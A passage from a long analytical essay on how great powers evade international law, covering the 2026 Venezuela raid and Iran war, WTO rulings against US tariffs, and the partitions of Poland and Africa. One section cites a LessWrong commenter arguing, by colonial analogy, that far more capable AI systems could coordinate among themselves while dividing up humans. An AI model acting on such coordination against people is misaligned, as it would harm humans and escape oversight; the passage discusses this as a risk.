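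Venezuela's new leaders also put up little resistance for outsiders to support. Rodríguez called Maduro the country's only president and demanded his release, but Trump and Rubio threatened more force if her government did not cooperate. By 8 March, her government had freed 621 political prisoners, passed a law letting private companies control oil production and sales, and restored relations with the United States. The Trump administration has since collected more than $13 billion from Venezuelan oil sales and uses its control of the money to pressure Rodríguez. Venezuelans who voted for González instead got a government led by Rodríguez, Maduro's deputy, under American direction.

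### Courts and Congress after the raid

American courts will probably try Maduro even if his capture was illegal. The long-standing Ker-Frisbie doctrine lets them try a defendant however the authorities captured him. On 2 September Maduro's lawyer asked the judge to dismiss the charges on grounds of immunity, according to Ammon News' *Venezuela's Maduro asserts immunity, urges US judge to dismiss charges* (2026). If the judge refuses, the trial is due to start on 1 June 2027. Chatham House doubts that the immunity argument will succeed, since it did not help Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American troops captured in 1989–90.

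The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Trump did not ask it to approve the raid. The Justice Department's lawyers advised that he "likely could conclude" the raid would not be a war in the constitutional sense. They thought that even losing the whole strike force would not mean casualties on the scale of a war, citing the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam for comparison. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) points out that the lawyers did not try to decide whether the raid was legal under international law. They also treated the UN Charter as not binding on the president.

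On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action in Venezuela. Six days later two Republicans changed sides, and Vice-President JD Vance broke a tie to block it. The House rejected a similar measure on a tied vote. Congress could vote on the raid only after Maduro was in a Brooklyn jail, but it had much more influence over the war in Nicaragua because the contras needed money every year.

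### The war with Iran

The United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme when American and Israeli forces launched hundreds of air strikes on the country on 28 February. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

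The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks failed within days and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June they signed a memorandum meant to end the war and lift both blockades. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the United States resumed its blockade six days later.

The State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a legal defence of the war on 21 April, almost two months after it began. In the statement, available in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he called the attack "only the latest round" of a continuing armed conflict. He argued that the United States was defending itself and, at Israel's request, Israel. He pointed to Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, its support for armed groups and its nuclear programme. If the conflict had never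 stopped, the United States would not need to identify a new attack in February 2026.

Most international lawyers reject this. A survey of the debate in Just Security found broad agreement that neither country had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. The argument would also let a state use an old attack to justify a new war years later. Another contributor to Just Security thinks the critics are too certain, because the long history of hostilities with Iran makes this case very different from Venezuela. The distinction is fair, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel and Venezuela had attacked nobody, but it only makes the American case on Iran less weak, not strong.

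On 11 March, the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received only four votes.

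The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reports that 135 other states co-sponsored the adopted resolution. That is close to the 141 that voted against Russia in March 2022, but this time the condemned country had itself been attacked from the air. The co-sponsors had good legal grounds, since being attacked does not entitle a state to bomb its neighbours' civilians. But nearly all of them could have asked for the resolution to mention how the war began.

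### How Iran limited the war

Venezuela's forces could not stop the raid, and its leaders gave in afterwards. Iran could not defeat the United States either, but it could make the war expensive. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Closing it caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record and raised prices around the world, including for American voters. The American military had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November.

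The United States narrowed its aims as the costs of the war grew. At first it sought regime change in Iran, among other goals, but later it concentrated on nuclear negotiations and on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the American attack. Congress did not stop the war, but voters could still punish the president's party for it. In November the Republicans lost control of Congress in a landslide that many commentators blamed partly on the war and its effect on prices.

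Iran's resistance has not forced the United States to give up. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that by 4 December American forces had redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait. Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. Trump said the blockade was working well enough that he needed neither new strikes nor a deal. Fighting continued, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in November that it had not returned to its early intensity.

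The threat to the strait also did not prevent the attack. Perhaps the Trump administration did not believe that Iran would carry it out. Iran had responded more cautiously in June 2025, when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites, and that war had ended after twelve days. A weaker state's ability to retaliate deters a stronger state only if the stronger state expects retaliation before it attacks.

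Much of the harm fell on people outside the conflict. Attacks in and around the strait have killed at least 24 seafarers, and poor countries that import their fuel have had to pay more for it. Iran's strikes also led Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain to attack it.

### Why Russia's invasion drew a stronger response

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the General Assembly condemned the invasion and suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council. Oona Hathaway contrasted that response with the silence over Venezuela and Iran, which she told Verbruggen was "the most foreboding sign about the health of the international legal order". Many governments did speak up in January, so the silence she describes is the lack of a collective response.

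Speed may be one reason. Ukraine survived the first weeks of Russia's invasion, which gave other countries time to help, whereas nobody could have reached Caracas before the raid was over. But the war with Iran has lasted nine months and has not led to sanctions on the United States. American control of Venezuela's oil money has lasted even longer, so governments have had time to oppose that too.

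Few governments wanted to defend Maduro, or an Iranian regime that had just killed thousands of protesters. This probably softened their statements about the United States. It is a less convincing reason for doing nothing, because a government can reject both the ruler and the attack. Chile, for example, did not recognise Maduro but firmly condemned the raid.

Military help would have risked a war between nuclear powers, which is also why NATO would not fight Russia in Ukraine. China, at least, could have applied economic pressure. In 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. It could have done so again for Venezuela or Iran, but it was evidently less willing to risk its trade for them than for itself.

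European governments had more to lose by opposing the United States, because they rely on it for their own defence and for many of the weapons they send to Ukraine. They did unite against Trump when he threatened Greenland, but they seem to have accepted the risk only when the threat was to Europe itself.

None of this fully explains why the General Assembly held no vote against the United States. In 1989 American forces invaded Panama to capture Noriega, another unpopular ruler whom the United States accused of drug trafficking. The main fighting was over in days, and American allies were at least as dependent on the United States as they are now. The Assembly still called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law", by 75 votes to 20 with 40 abstentions. That vote did not materially harm the United States, and a vote in 2026 probably wouldn't have either.

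Governments may have kept quiet because they feared Trump's tariffs, in which case they could speak up again under another president. But Gowan says many governments no longer trust the UN or international law to protect them and are spending heavily on their own defence instead. If so, they may not bother with such votes even when they have nothing to fear.

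## Trade rulings enforced by rivals' tariffs

Fear of American tariffs may have kept governments quiet about Venezuela and Iran. In 2003 the United States faced the threat of tariffs itself. It had lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over its tariffs on steel, and the European Union was preparing to tax $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs less than a month after the United States lost its appeal. This is one of the clearest cases of a great power obeying an international ruling. The United States has since disabled the WTO appeals court that ruled against it.

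### From a panel to a penalty

A WTO member that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first try to settle the matter through talks. If that fails, it can ask for a panel, usually of three experts. Either side can appeal the panel's legal findings to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges who hear cases in threes. The treaty text on EUR-Lex gives the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, the power to set up panels, adopt reports and authorise retaliation. It does all three unless every member present objects, including the one that brought the case. The accused member can delay a panel by objecting to the first request, but it has no veto like the one the United States used against Nicaragua.

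Setting up a panel and adopting its report usually takes up to nine months, or twelve with an appeal, according to WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. The appeal should take 60 days and never more than 90, according to the Cato Institute (2019), an American think tank. Cases often take longer, and the steel case took eighteen months.

The loser then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. If it doesn't, the two sides negotiate compensation, and if they can't agree, the winner may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. This countermeasure may not exceed the harm the breach does to the winner, and an arbitrator sets the limit if the two sides dispute it. Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that retaliation's general purpose is to make the loser comply, but that adjudicators setting the amount have given more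 weight to restoring the balance between the two sides.

A penalty equal to the damage is a weak deterrent, and the WTO's penalty also starts late. WTO remedies aim to change future conduct and offer no reparation for past harm. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this approach to the practice of the WTO's predecessor in the 1950s and 1960s. A government can cheat for several rounds of the repeated game before any punishment begins, and if it drops an illegal tariff just before its deadline, it owes nothing for the years when it collected the money.

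*WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) reports that the vast majority of WTO rulings lead to compliance and that retaliation is a rare last resort. One exception is a 2001 ruling against the United States over Japanese steel, on which it was still filing status reports in November 2026.

### The steel tariffs of 2002–03

Bush imposed the tariffs in March 2002. They ranged from 8 to 30 percent on ten categories of steel and were to last at most three years, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Steel Tariffs The Big Picture For Small Business*. WTO rules allow temporary "safeguards" like these when a sudden surge of imports seriously injures an industry, and Bush could point to more than 30 American steel companies that had declared bankruptcy in four years. He exempted America's free-trade partners and about 100 developing countries, so most of the burden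 fell on the EU and Japan.

The EU and seven other members brought cases and won before a panel in July 2003. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings on 10 November. The American Society of International Law's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel* reports that the judges objected that the American trade commission had never logically explained how the developments cited by the United States led to the surge, but did not question whether they might have.

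The EU promised to retaliate five days after the ruling became official. Its list covered Florida produce, clothes made in the Southeast and Harley-Davidson motorcycles, and a Washington think tank quoted in The Washington Times (2003) thought it was "designed to maximize political pain for Republicans in 2004." RFE/RL (2003) noted that orange juice was a shrewd choice because Bush had won Florida by only a handful of votes. The other winners could together have added up to $1.2 billion. The EU's list amounted to only some 0.02 percent of a US economy of about $11 trillion, so if it frightened the White House, that was because the losses would fall on voters Bush needed.

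President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, six days before the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling, according to the European Commission's record of the case. He said they had "achieved their purpose". But according to a commentary in The Washington Times (2003), 31 steel companies with a third of American capacity were still trying to get out of bankruptcy, and the real reason for lifting the tariffs was the threat of European retaliation.

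Pressure at home is a better alternative explanation for Bush's decision to lift the tariffs than the one he gave. Manufacturers in steel-using states such as Michigan were angry that the tariffs made them pay more for steel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*. The steelworkers' union, however, wanted the tariffs kept. Its president, quoted in The Vindicator's *White House faces steel-tariff decision*, asked whether Bush would "knuckle under" to European blackmail.

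The timing suggests that the European threat led Bush to lift the tariffs. Steel users had complained since March 2002 and had won exemptions for many products, yet the tariffs stayed in place for 21 months, and the White House had planned to keep them until 2005. The new factor in December 2003 was a date on which the EU could lawfully retaliate. The ruling seems to have mattered too, since Bush kept the tariffs even after the EU approved a retaliation list in June 2002. But American law also required a midpoint review of the tariffs, and the trade commission reported in September 2003, so Bush had to reconsider them that autumn anyway.

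The pressure from steel users and the European threat of retaliation also overlapped. A coalition of steel users, quoted in Recycling Today's *WTO Rules Against U.S. in Steel Tariffs*, gave the danger of retaliation as one of its reasons for ending the tariffs. The European list of retaliation targets also turned orange growers and motorcycle makers, who had no particular stake in steel, into opponents of the steel tariffs. The steel users probably made the tariffs easier to give up, and the European deadline probably determined when they ended. Even so, the United States had kept the illegal tariffs for 21 of the planned 36 months without penalty.

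### Antigua wins and cannot collect

Few WTO members could have drawn up such a list. Antigua, which beat the United States over online gambling, has fewer than 100,000 people. It claimed $3.44 billion a year in damages, while the United States put the harm at $500,000, according to the Taipei Times (2007). The American trade office pointed out that Antigua's claim was more than three times the size of its economy. The arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, which the American economy at the time produced in under a minute.

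Antigua argued that tariffs would hardly affect the United States and would badly damage its own economy, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains. The arbitrator therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, meaning it could distribute American films, music and software without permission, up to the annual limit. Antigua's lawyer called this "a very potent weapon".

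Antigua moved to use the remedy in 2013, telling the WTO that the United States had never offered a settlement (IP-Watch 2013). A year later, it again strongly criticized the United States but did not directly threaten to use the remedy. By 2017, Antigua calculated that it was owed about $200 million, and the United States had offered about $2 million (IP-Watch 2017). The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists it as pending.

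Larger economies gained more from the same dispute than Antigua did, though they hadn't brought it. After losing, the United States set out to withdraw its promise to open its gambling market, which WTO rules permit if it compensates the members affected. The EU, Japan and Canada soon reached settlements that gave them better access to other American service markets, but Antigua, which had won the case, got no settlement.

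### How the United States stopped the appeals

The Dispute Settlement Body adopts rulings almost automatically, but it appoints Appellate Body judges by consensus, so a single objection keeps a seat empty. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needs three. The Biden administration continued the block. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

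The United States complains that the judges invented rights and obligations to which members had never agreed, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The objection has some merit, because a legislature can overrule a court by changing the law, but WTO members can hardly ever agree on a new text, so a bad interpretation tends to stay. Colombia answers that members can discuss reform while the court keeps working.

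A country that loses a trade case can now block the ruling by appealing, because the appeal court has no judges and the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The ruling does not become binding, and no retaliation is authorised. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In December 2022 panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2018 under Trump. The Biden administration said it would not remove them, and appealed the next month. India and Indonesia have also appealed into the void.

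The EU had not waited for a ruling that time. In June 2018 it taxed about €2.8 billion of American goods, again including motorcycles. It stopped in 2022, after Biden agreed to let in a quota of European steel duty-free. Retaliation had won the EU a partial concession after more than three years. In 2003, a ruling and the threat of retaliation had ended the tariffs completely before the EU taxed anything.

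In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators, under a clause in the WTO's existing rules. By joining, China became a great power that accepts appeals it can lose, and in July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely against it and for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

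The United States has not joined, so it can still block a panel ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil, which faces additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, asked for a panel in November 2026, and the United States objected. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can block the ruling with such an appeal.

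### The tariffs of 2025 and after

In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. He cited drugs arriving from Canada, Mexico and China as one emergency and large trade deficits as another, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026). Many of the rates exceeded the maximums the United States had promised in the WTO, and they differed from country to country. WTO rules normally forbid both.

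Most governments did not retaliate. China matched the American increases until April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent. It also restricted rare earth exports. In May each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. Canada imposed tariffs on American goods but dropped many of them in September 2025. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, never used them, and accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its own goods.

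The Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026, ruling by six votes to three that the 1977 law does not authorise any tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Two of the six justices in the majority were Trump appointees. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court mainly reasoned that the act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax.

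Four days later a new 10 percent tariff took effect under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary restrictions in some balance-of-payments situations. In May the Court of International Trade, a federal court, ruled that this tariff was unlawful too, but it granted relief only to the parties to the case, and the government appealed. The tariff stayed in force for its full 150 days (James, 2026, *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). The administration then turned to Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) describes duties over forced labour on 60 partners in July and a further proposal in November about excess factory capacity. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026)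 gives the proposed ceilings.

| Legal basis | Main rates | Dates | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | 10 percent or more, briefly 145 for China | February 2025 to February 2026 | The Supreme Court struck it down |
| Section 122 | 10 percent | 24 February to 24 July 2026 | It expired after a lower court had ruled against it |
| Section 301, forced labour | 10 to 12.5 percent | Since July 2026 | In force |
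| Section 301, excess capacity | Ceilings of 15 to 35 percent for most goods | Proposed on 25 November 2026 | Hearings to come, perhaps in force from January |

In August 2026, after talks collapsed, Trump put 50 percent tariffs on $20 billion of imports from Canada. Canada retaliated again in September with tariffs on more than 700 American products worth the same amount, from steel and dairy to appliances, according to Xinhua's *Canada announces counter-tariffs on over 700 U.S. goods* (2026). The Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) described this as showing other governments whether a smaller American ally could withstand Trump's pressure.

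### Rivals, judges or the WTO?

The WTO has restrained the United States least. It has issued no binding ruling on any of these tariffs, and the United States could prevent one by appealing. WTO rules may still restrain other members more, since most trade among them continues on WTO terms.

American judges removed far more when they struck down the emergency tariffs for every country at once. The government had refunded about $100 billion by August, according to KABC's *$100B Returned to Importers Following Tariff Court Ruling* (2026), whereas the WTO would not have ordered any refund. But the money goes to American importers, not to the foreign companies that lost sales. The justices were also interpreting an American statute, so Congress could authorise the same tariffs by passing a new law.

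The administration has also been replacing the tariffs it lost. The July tariffs should raise about half as much as the emergency tariffs would have, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs*. The November proposal would go further, and the 15 percent ceiling for the EU and Japan is the rate they had accepted before the Supreme Court ruled. Section 301 is also easier to defend in court, and a federal appeals court in 2025 upheld tariffs on China that Trump had imposed under it in his first term. In the end, judges may have forced the administration to hold investigations and hearings without lowering the rates much.

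China is the best evidence that rivals can restrain American tariffs. Nine months before the Supreme Court ruled, its retaliation helped bring the American rate down from 145 percent. The new 20 percent duty on most Chinese goods stays within the limit set by a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official as saying that both countries were "seeking stability". But the EU and Japan also obtained limits, by making concessions rather than retaliating, and some Chinese goods would face a total of 45 percent once older tariffs are added. China seems to have stopped the escalation without winning better treatment than the countries that made concessions.

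Canada's case is weaker than it first looks, because its reply to the American tariff had little to do with Trump's decision in October to exempt Canadian plywood, packing crates and some machinery. Reuters' *Trump ends tariffs on some Canadian products, aiming to help Senator Collins* (2026) reports that the exemptions were meant to help a Republican senator in a close race in Maine. Farmers there needed the goods, and the American tariff itself was hurting them, much as the steel tariffs had hurt Michigan's manufacturers. Trump made up for the exemptions by taxing other Canadian products, including canoes and wooden coffins.

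Americans' losses may explain the easing of US tariffs better than any foreign government's response does. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that Americans bore about 90 percent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Trump paused the highest rates on most countries in April 2025, before any court had ruled, because investors were selling US government bonds.

These restraints do little for a country with no large market to close. Cambodia paid a 19 percent tariff until February 2026, when the rate fell to 10 percent because an American maker of educational toys had won a lawsuit. The ceiling now proposed for Cambodia is 18 percent.

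## The partitions of Poland and Africa by rival powers

In a balance of power, no state can dominate the rest. This can protect a third party with no say in the powers' bargains, because each power has a reason to stop the others from seizing it. But the powers can also keep their balance by dividing the third party among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland between 1772 and 1795, and European governments did it to most of Africa a century later.

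### The colonised prophet

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws with people as they used among themselves. In a discussion of how easily AI systems might coordinate, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, answers him with an analogy from colonial history. The commenter imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who has noticed how often the Europeans fight each other. The prophet reasons that whatever laws keep the peace among them will benefit his people too, and that his people need only register as a nation, sign treaties and "rely on the same balance of power". The commenter thinks the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", because European rivals still managed to divide up other continents more or less peacefully.

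The commenter also finds it odd that groups that could cooperate against outsiders could not keep the peace among themselves. One likely reason is that dividing land takes less trust than keeping a lasting peace. Each power can occupy its share immediately and see whether the others have taken more than theirs.

### Poland, 1772–95

In the 1760s the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, but it had a small army and a parliament that a single member could paralyse. Catherine the Great of Russia largely controlled it through a king she had helped to install. Russia was also winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was threatening to fight rather than let Russia take Ottoman lands on the Danube. Frederick the Great of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn in, so he promoted a plan for Russia to take Polish land instead, while Austria and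 Prussia took some as compensation.

The three powers signed the treaties in August 1772, and Poland lost nearly 30 percent of its territory. They then made the Polish parliament ratify the loss. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three powers divided what was left.

| Power | Taken in 1772 (km²) | Taken in 1793 (km²) | Total by 1795 (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 250,000 | 462,000 |
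| Prussia | 36,000 | 58,000 | 149,000 |
| Austria | 83,000 | None | 130,000 |

The powers balanced their shares more by their value to each recipient than by area. Prussia's share in the first partition was the smallest, but it joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom and gave Frederick control of much of Poland's trade. Russia's was the largest, but Russia had already dominated the whole country. The balance restrained Russia, which had to share Poland with its neighbours and give up some of its aims on the Danube, but the powers achieved it by taking Polish land.

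The Poles also tried the prophet's strategy. In March 1790 they signed a defensive alliance with Prussia, which then wanted an ally against Austria or Russia. The next year they adopted a constitution that would have made their government much stronger, and Prussia did not want a strong neighbour. When Russia invaded in May 1792, Prussia refused to help, arguing that the Poles had not consulted it about the constitution. Within a year it had joined Russia in the second partition. A national uprising in 1794 failed, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

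*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) argues that a buffer state between two rivals is in danger because each rival fears that the other will conquer it first and gain an advantage. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. In repeated-game terms, the punishment for breaking such a promise was too mild in Poland's case, because if Russia and Prussia stopped sparing Poland, each got a piece of it.

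No other power stopped the partitions. In 1854, almost sixty years after Poland disappeared from the map, the British jurist Robert Phillimore wrote that great jurists of all countries had condemned them.

### The Berlin Conference

Leopold II of Belgium wanted other governments to recognise his private venture in the Congo, and Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, hosted a conference on the region from November 1884 to February 1885. No African ruler took part. The fourteen governments that attended were Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the Ottoman Empire, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden-Norway and the United States.

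The delegates did not divide the whole continent at the table, as people often suppose. Governments drew most of the borders later, in treaties between pairs of them. The conference mainly agreed on rules to stop the claimants from fighting each other:

- Traders of all nations could do business in the Congo basin and use the Congo and Niger rivers.
- A power that claimed new land on the African coast had to notify the other signatories, so that they could object.
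- A power that occupied land on the coast had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and trade.
- Powers could declare their territories in the Congo basin neutral in a European war.

The signatories also promised to suppress the slave trade and look after the welfare of "native tribes", but Africans had no way to enforce these promises. John Kasson, an American delegate, suggested that a territorial claim should require the inhabitants' voluntary consent. The chairman replied that this raised delicate questions, and the conference did not adopt the idea.

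European agents signed treaties with many African rulers. Leopold's men had several hundred with Congolese chiefs, including one in which the chiefs of Ngombi and Mafela gave up their sovereignty for some cloth and another piece each month. These treaties helped European governments prove their claims against one another, but were of little use to the rulers who signed them. Jaja of Opobo, a palm-oil trader and king in what is now Nigeria, agreed to British protection in December 1884, but only after striking out a clause on free trade. He kept control of the trade, and in 1887 a British consul invited him to talks, arrested him and sent him into exile.

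Much the same had happened in India. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) writes that many Indian leaders took Britain's treaties with states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and the lack of a mission was often a sign that it would invade. Fazal finds that African and Asian countries with only commercial treaties were more likely to disappear than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted European embassies and consulates.

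Leopold won recognition of his claim to the Congo, and his regime there forced people to gather rubber. Historians think millions died of violence, hunger and disease, though no reliable count exists.

### Peace among the colonisers

The rules worked much better for the Europeans. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows from several datasets that they took no colonial territory from each other by force between 1815 and 1914. One dataset lists 29 wars between European powers in the century before 1815, four of them over colonies, and 18 in the century after, none of them over colonies. Goettlich attributes much of this to law and to a shared belief that Europeans were "civilised" and the people they conquered were not, but accepts that peace in Europe between the main colonial rivals was also essential.

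Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Each argued at length that it had not trespassed on the other's territory. But Britain claimed a right of conquest over the Sudanese state, whose army it had just destroyed. The law against conquest thus had real force in 1898, but it did not protect the Sudanese.

This supports the LessWrong comment's main point, but the case is weaker because some third parties survived between the same powers in the same century.

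### Useful buffers

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin, since each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. Siam survived, but between 1893 and 1909 it had to give up large territories to both.

Afghanistan played a similar part between Russia and British India. Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh in 1885, and Britain prepared for war. Goettlich describes how a boundary commission then settled the dispute, with Russia keeping Panjdeh in exchange for other land. Afghanistan remained on the map, though Britain controlled its foreign relations until 1919. Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, and by that test Afghanistan's survival is debatable.

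### Belgium and its guarantors

In the Treaty of London of 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. Nobody invaded it for 75 years. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium if the other attacked it.

Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August 1914, and Britain declared war that night. This is the best evidence that a great power will fight for a promise to a small country, but Britain also had a strong interest in keeping a hostile power away from the Channel coast. Days earlier, the prime minister, H.H. Asquith, had told the king that the cabinet saw Belgium as a matter "rather one of policy than of legal obligation". The treaty still mattered, because the cabinet was deeply divided about helping France, and the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of the doubters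 to stay in the government.

The powers had also guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality, in 1867, and Germany invaded it two days before Belgium. Britain did not go to war over Luxembourg, which has no coast. The wording also differed from Belgium's, since Luxembourg's guarantee was collective and Britain had long held that it did not oblige any one power to act alone. That weaker wording probably reflected how little Britain had at stake in Luxembourg.

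Despite the guarantee, German troops invaded Belgium in 1914, killed more than 5,000 civilians that year and occupied almost the entire country for four years. Belgium's allies restored it after winning the war, but in 1795 no power strong enough to restore Poland had an interest in doing so.

### Ethiopia's victory

In 1889, Ethiopia and Italy signed a treaty written in Amharic and Italian. The Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign affairs through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Italy used the procedure agreed at the Berlin Conference to notify the other powers of a protectorate over Ethiopia, and most accepted it. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, renounced the treaty.

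Menelik had also been buying modern rifles, some of them from Italy itself. In 1890 the powers had agreed at Brussels to restrict imports of firearms into much of Africa, as part of a treaty against the slave trade, so few other African rulers could have armed themselves as well as he did. On 1 March 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed a much smaller Italian force at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, and Britain and France soon sent missions to negotiate with him.

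In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed among themselves on how to protect their interests if Ethiopia fell apart. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and conquered the country. The League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941, after British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

### How often states died

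These cases could be unrepresentative, so Fazal's data are a useful check. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, when there were only a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. According to Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012), such a death can bring forced migration, regional instability and famine.

Fazal's 2004 article used event-history analysis to estimate how a state's characteristics affect its risk of dying over time. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others, even after accounting for power and alliances. A state's own power had little clear effect on its survival. Lemke's *How States Die*, which uses a much wider definition of a state, also finds no relationship between strength and survival. Adwa therefore doesn't show that a stronger army usually saves a third party.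 Many weak states survived because no neighbour wanted them, and a buffer strong enough to hold off one neighbour could still lose to two.

Resistance seems to matter more after a conquest. About half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of recovery.

The data understate what happened in Africa because lists of this kind mostly count states that other governments recognised, and the Europeans had refused to recognise most African kingdoms before conquering them.

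### The change after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the UN Charter. She also notes that nuclear weapons made war between great powers more dangerous, and that trade let countries buy resources they would once have had to seize. These changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

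In a review of Lemke's book, PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that death rates after 1945 fell more for groups that held territory without foreign recognition than for sovereign states. This finding fits the norm less well, because a norm that protects recognised states should have helped them most.

The norm also protects borders better than it protects the people inside them. The Soviet Union replaced Hungary's government in 1956 without annexing the country, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Because Zaire's borders were secure, its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, didn't need a strong army to defend the country and could concentrate on enriching himself.

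### What kept third parties alive

A weaker state was most likely to survive when a strong state stood to lose something by its destruction. Siam was useful to both of its neighbours, and Britain had its own reasons to defend Belgium. Fazal similarly finds in *State Death* that buffer states survive in the rare cases where something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives to conquer them. This protection lasts only as long as the strong state's interest does, and Poland lost Prussia's protection when Prussia no longer needed an ally.

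Menelik depended less on others' interests, because he could inflict more losses than Italy would accept. But he had to buy his rifles from European powers, and forty years later his successors could not match Italian aircraft.

A norm against conquest is the only one of these protections that can cover a state that is useless to the powers and too weak to fight. Weak states helped build the norm by writing it into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity, but it still depends heavily on strong states. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while Goettlich thinks powers are more likely to change how they apply it than to abandon it. Such a change could do great harm, as the nineteenth century shows. The powers then had a working rule against conquest but applied it mainly to each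 other.

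## What the cases share and what large studies show

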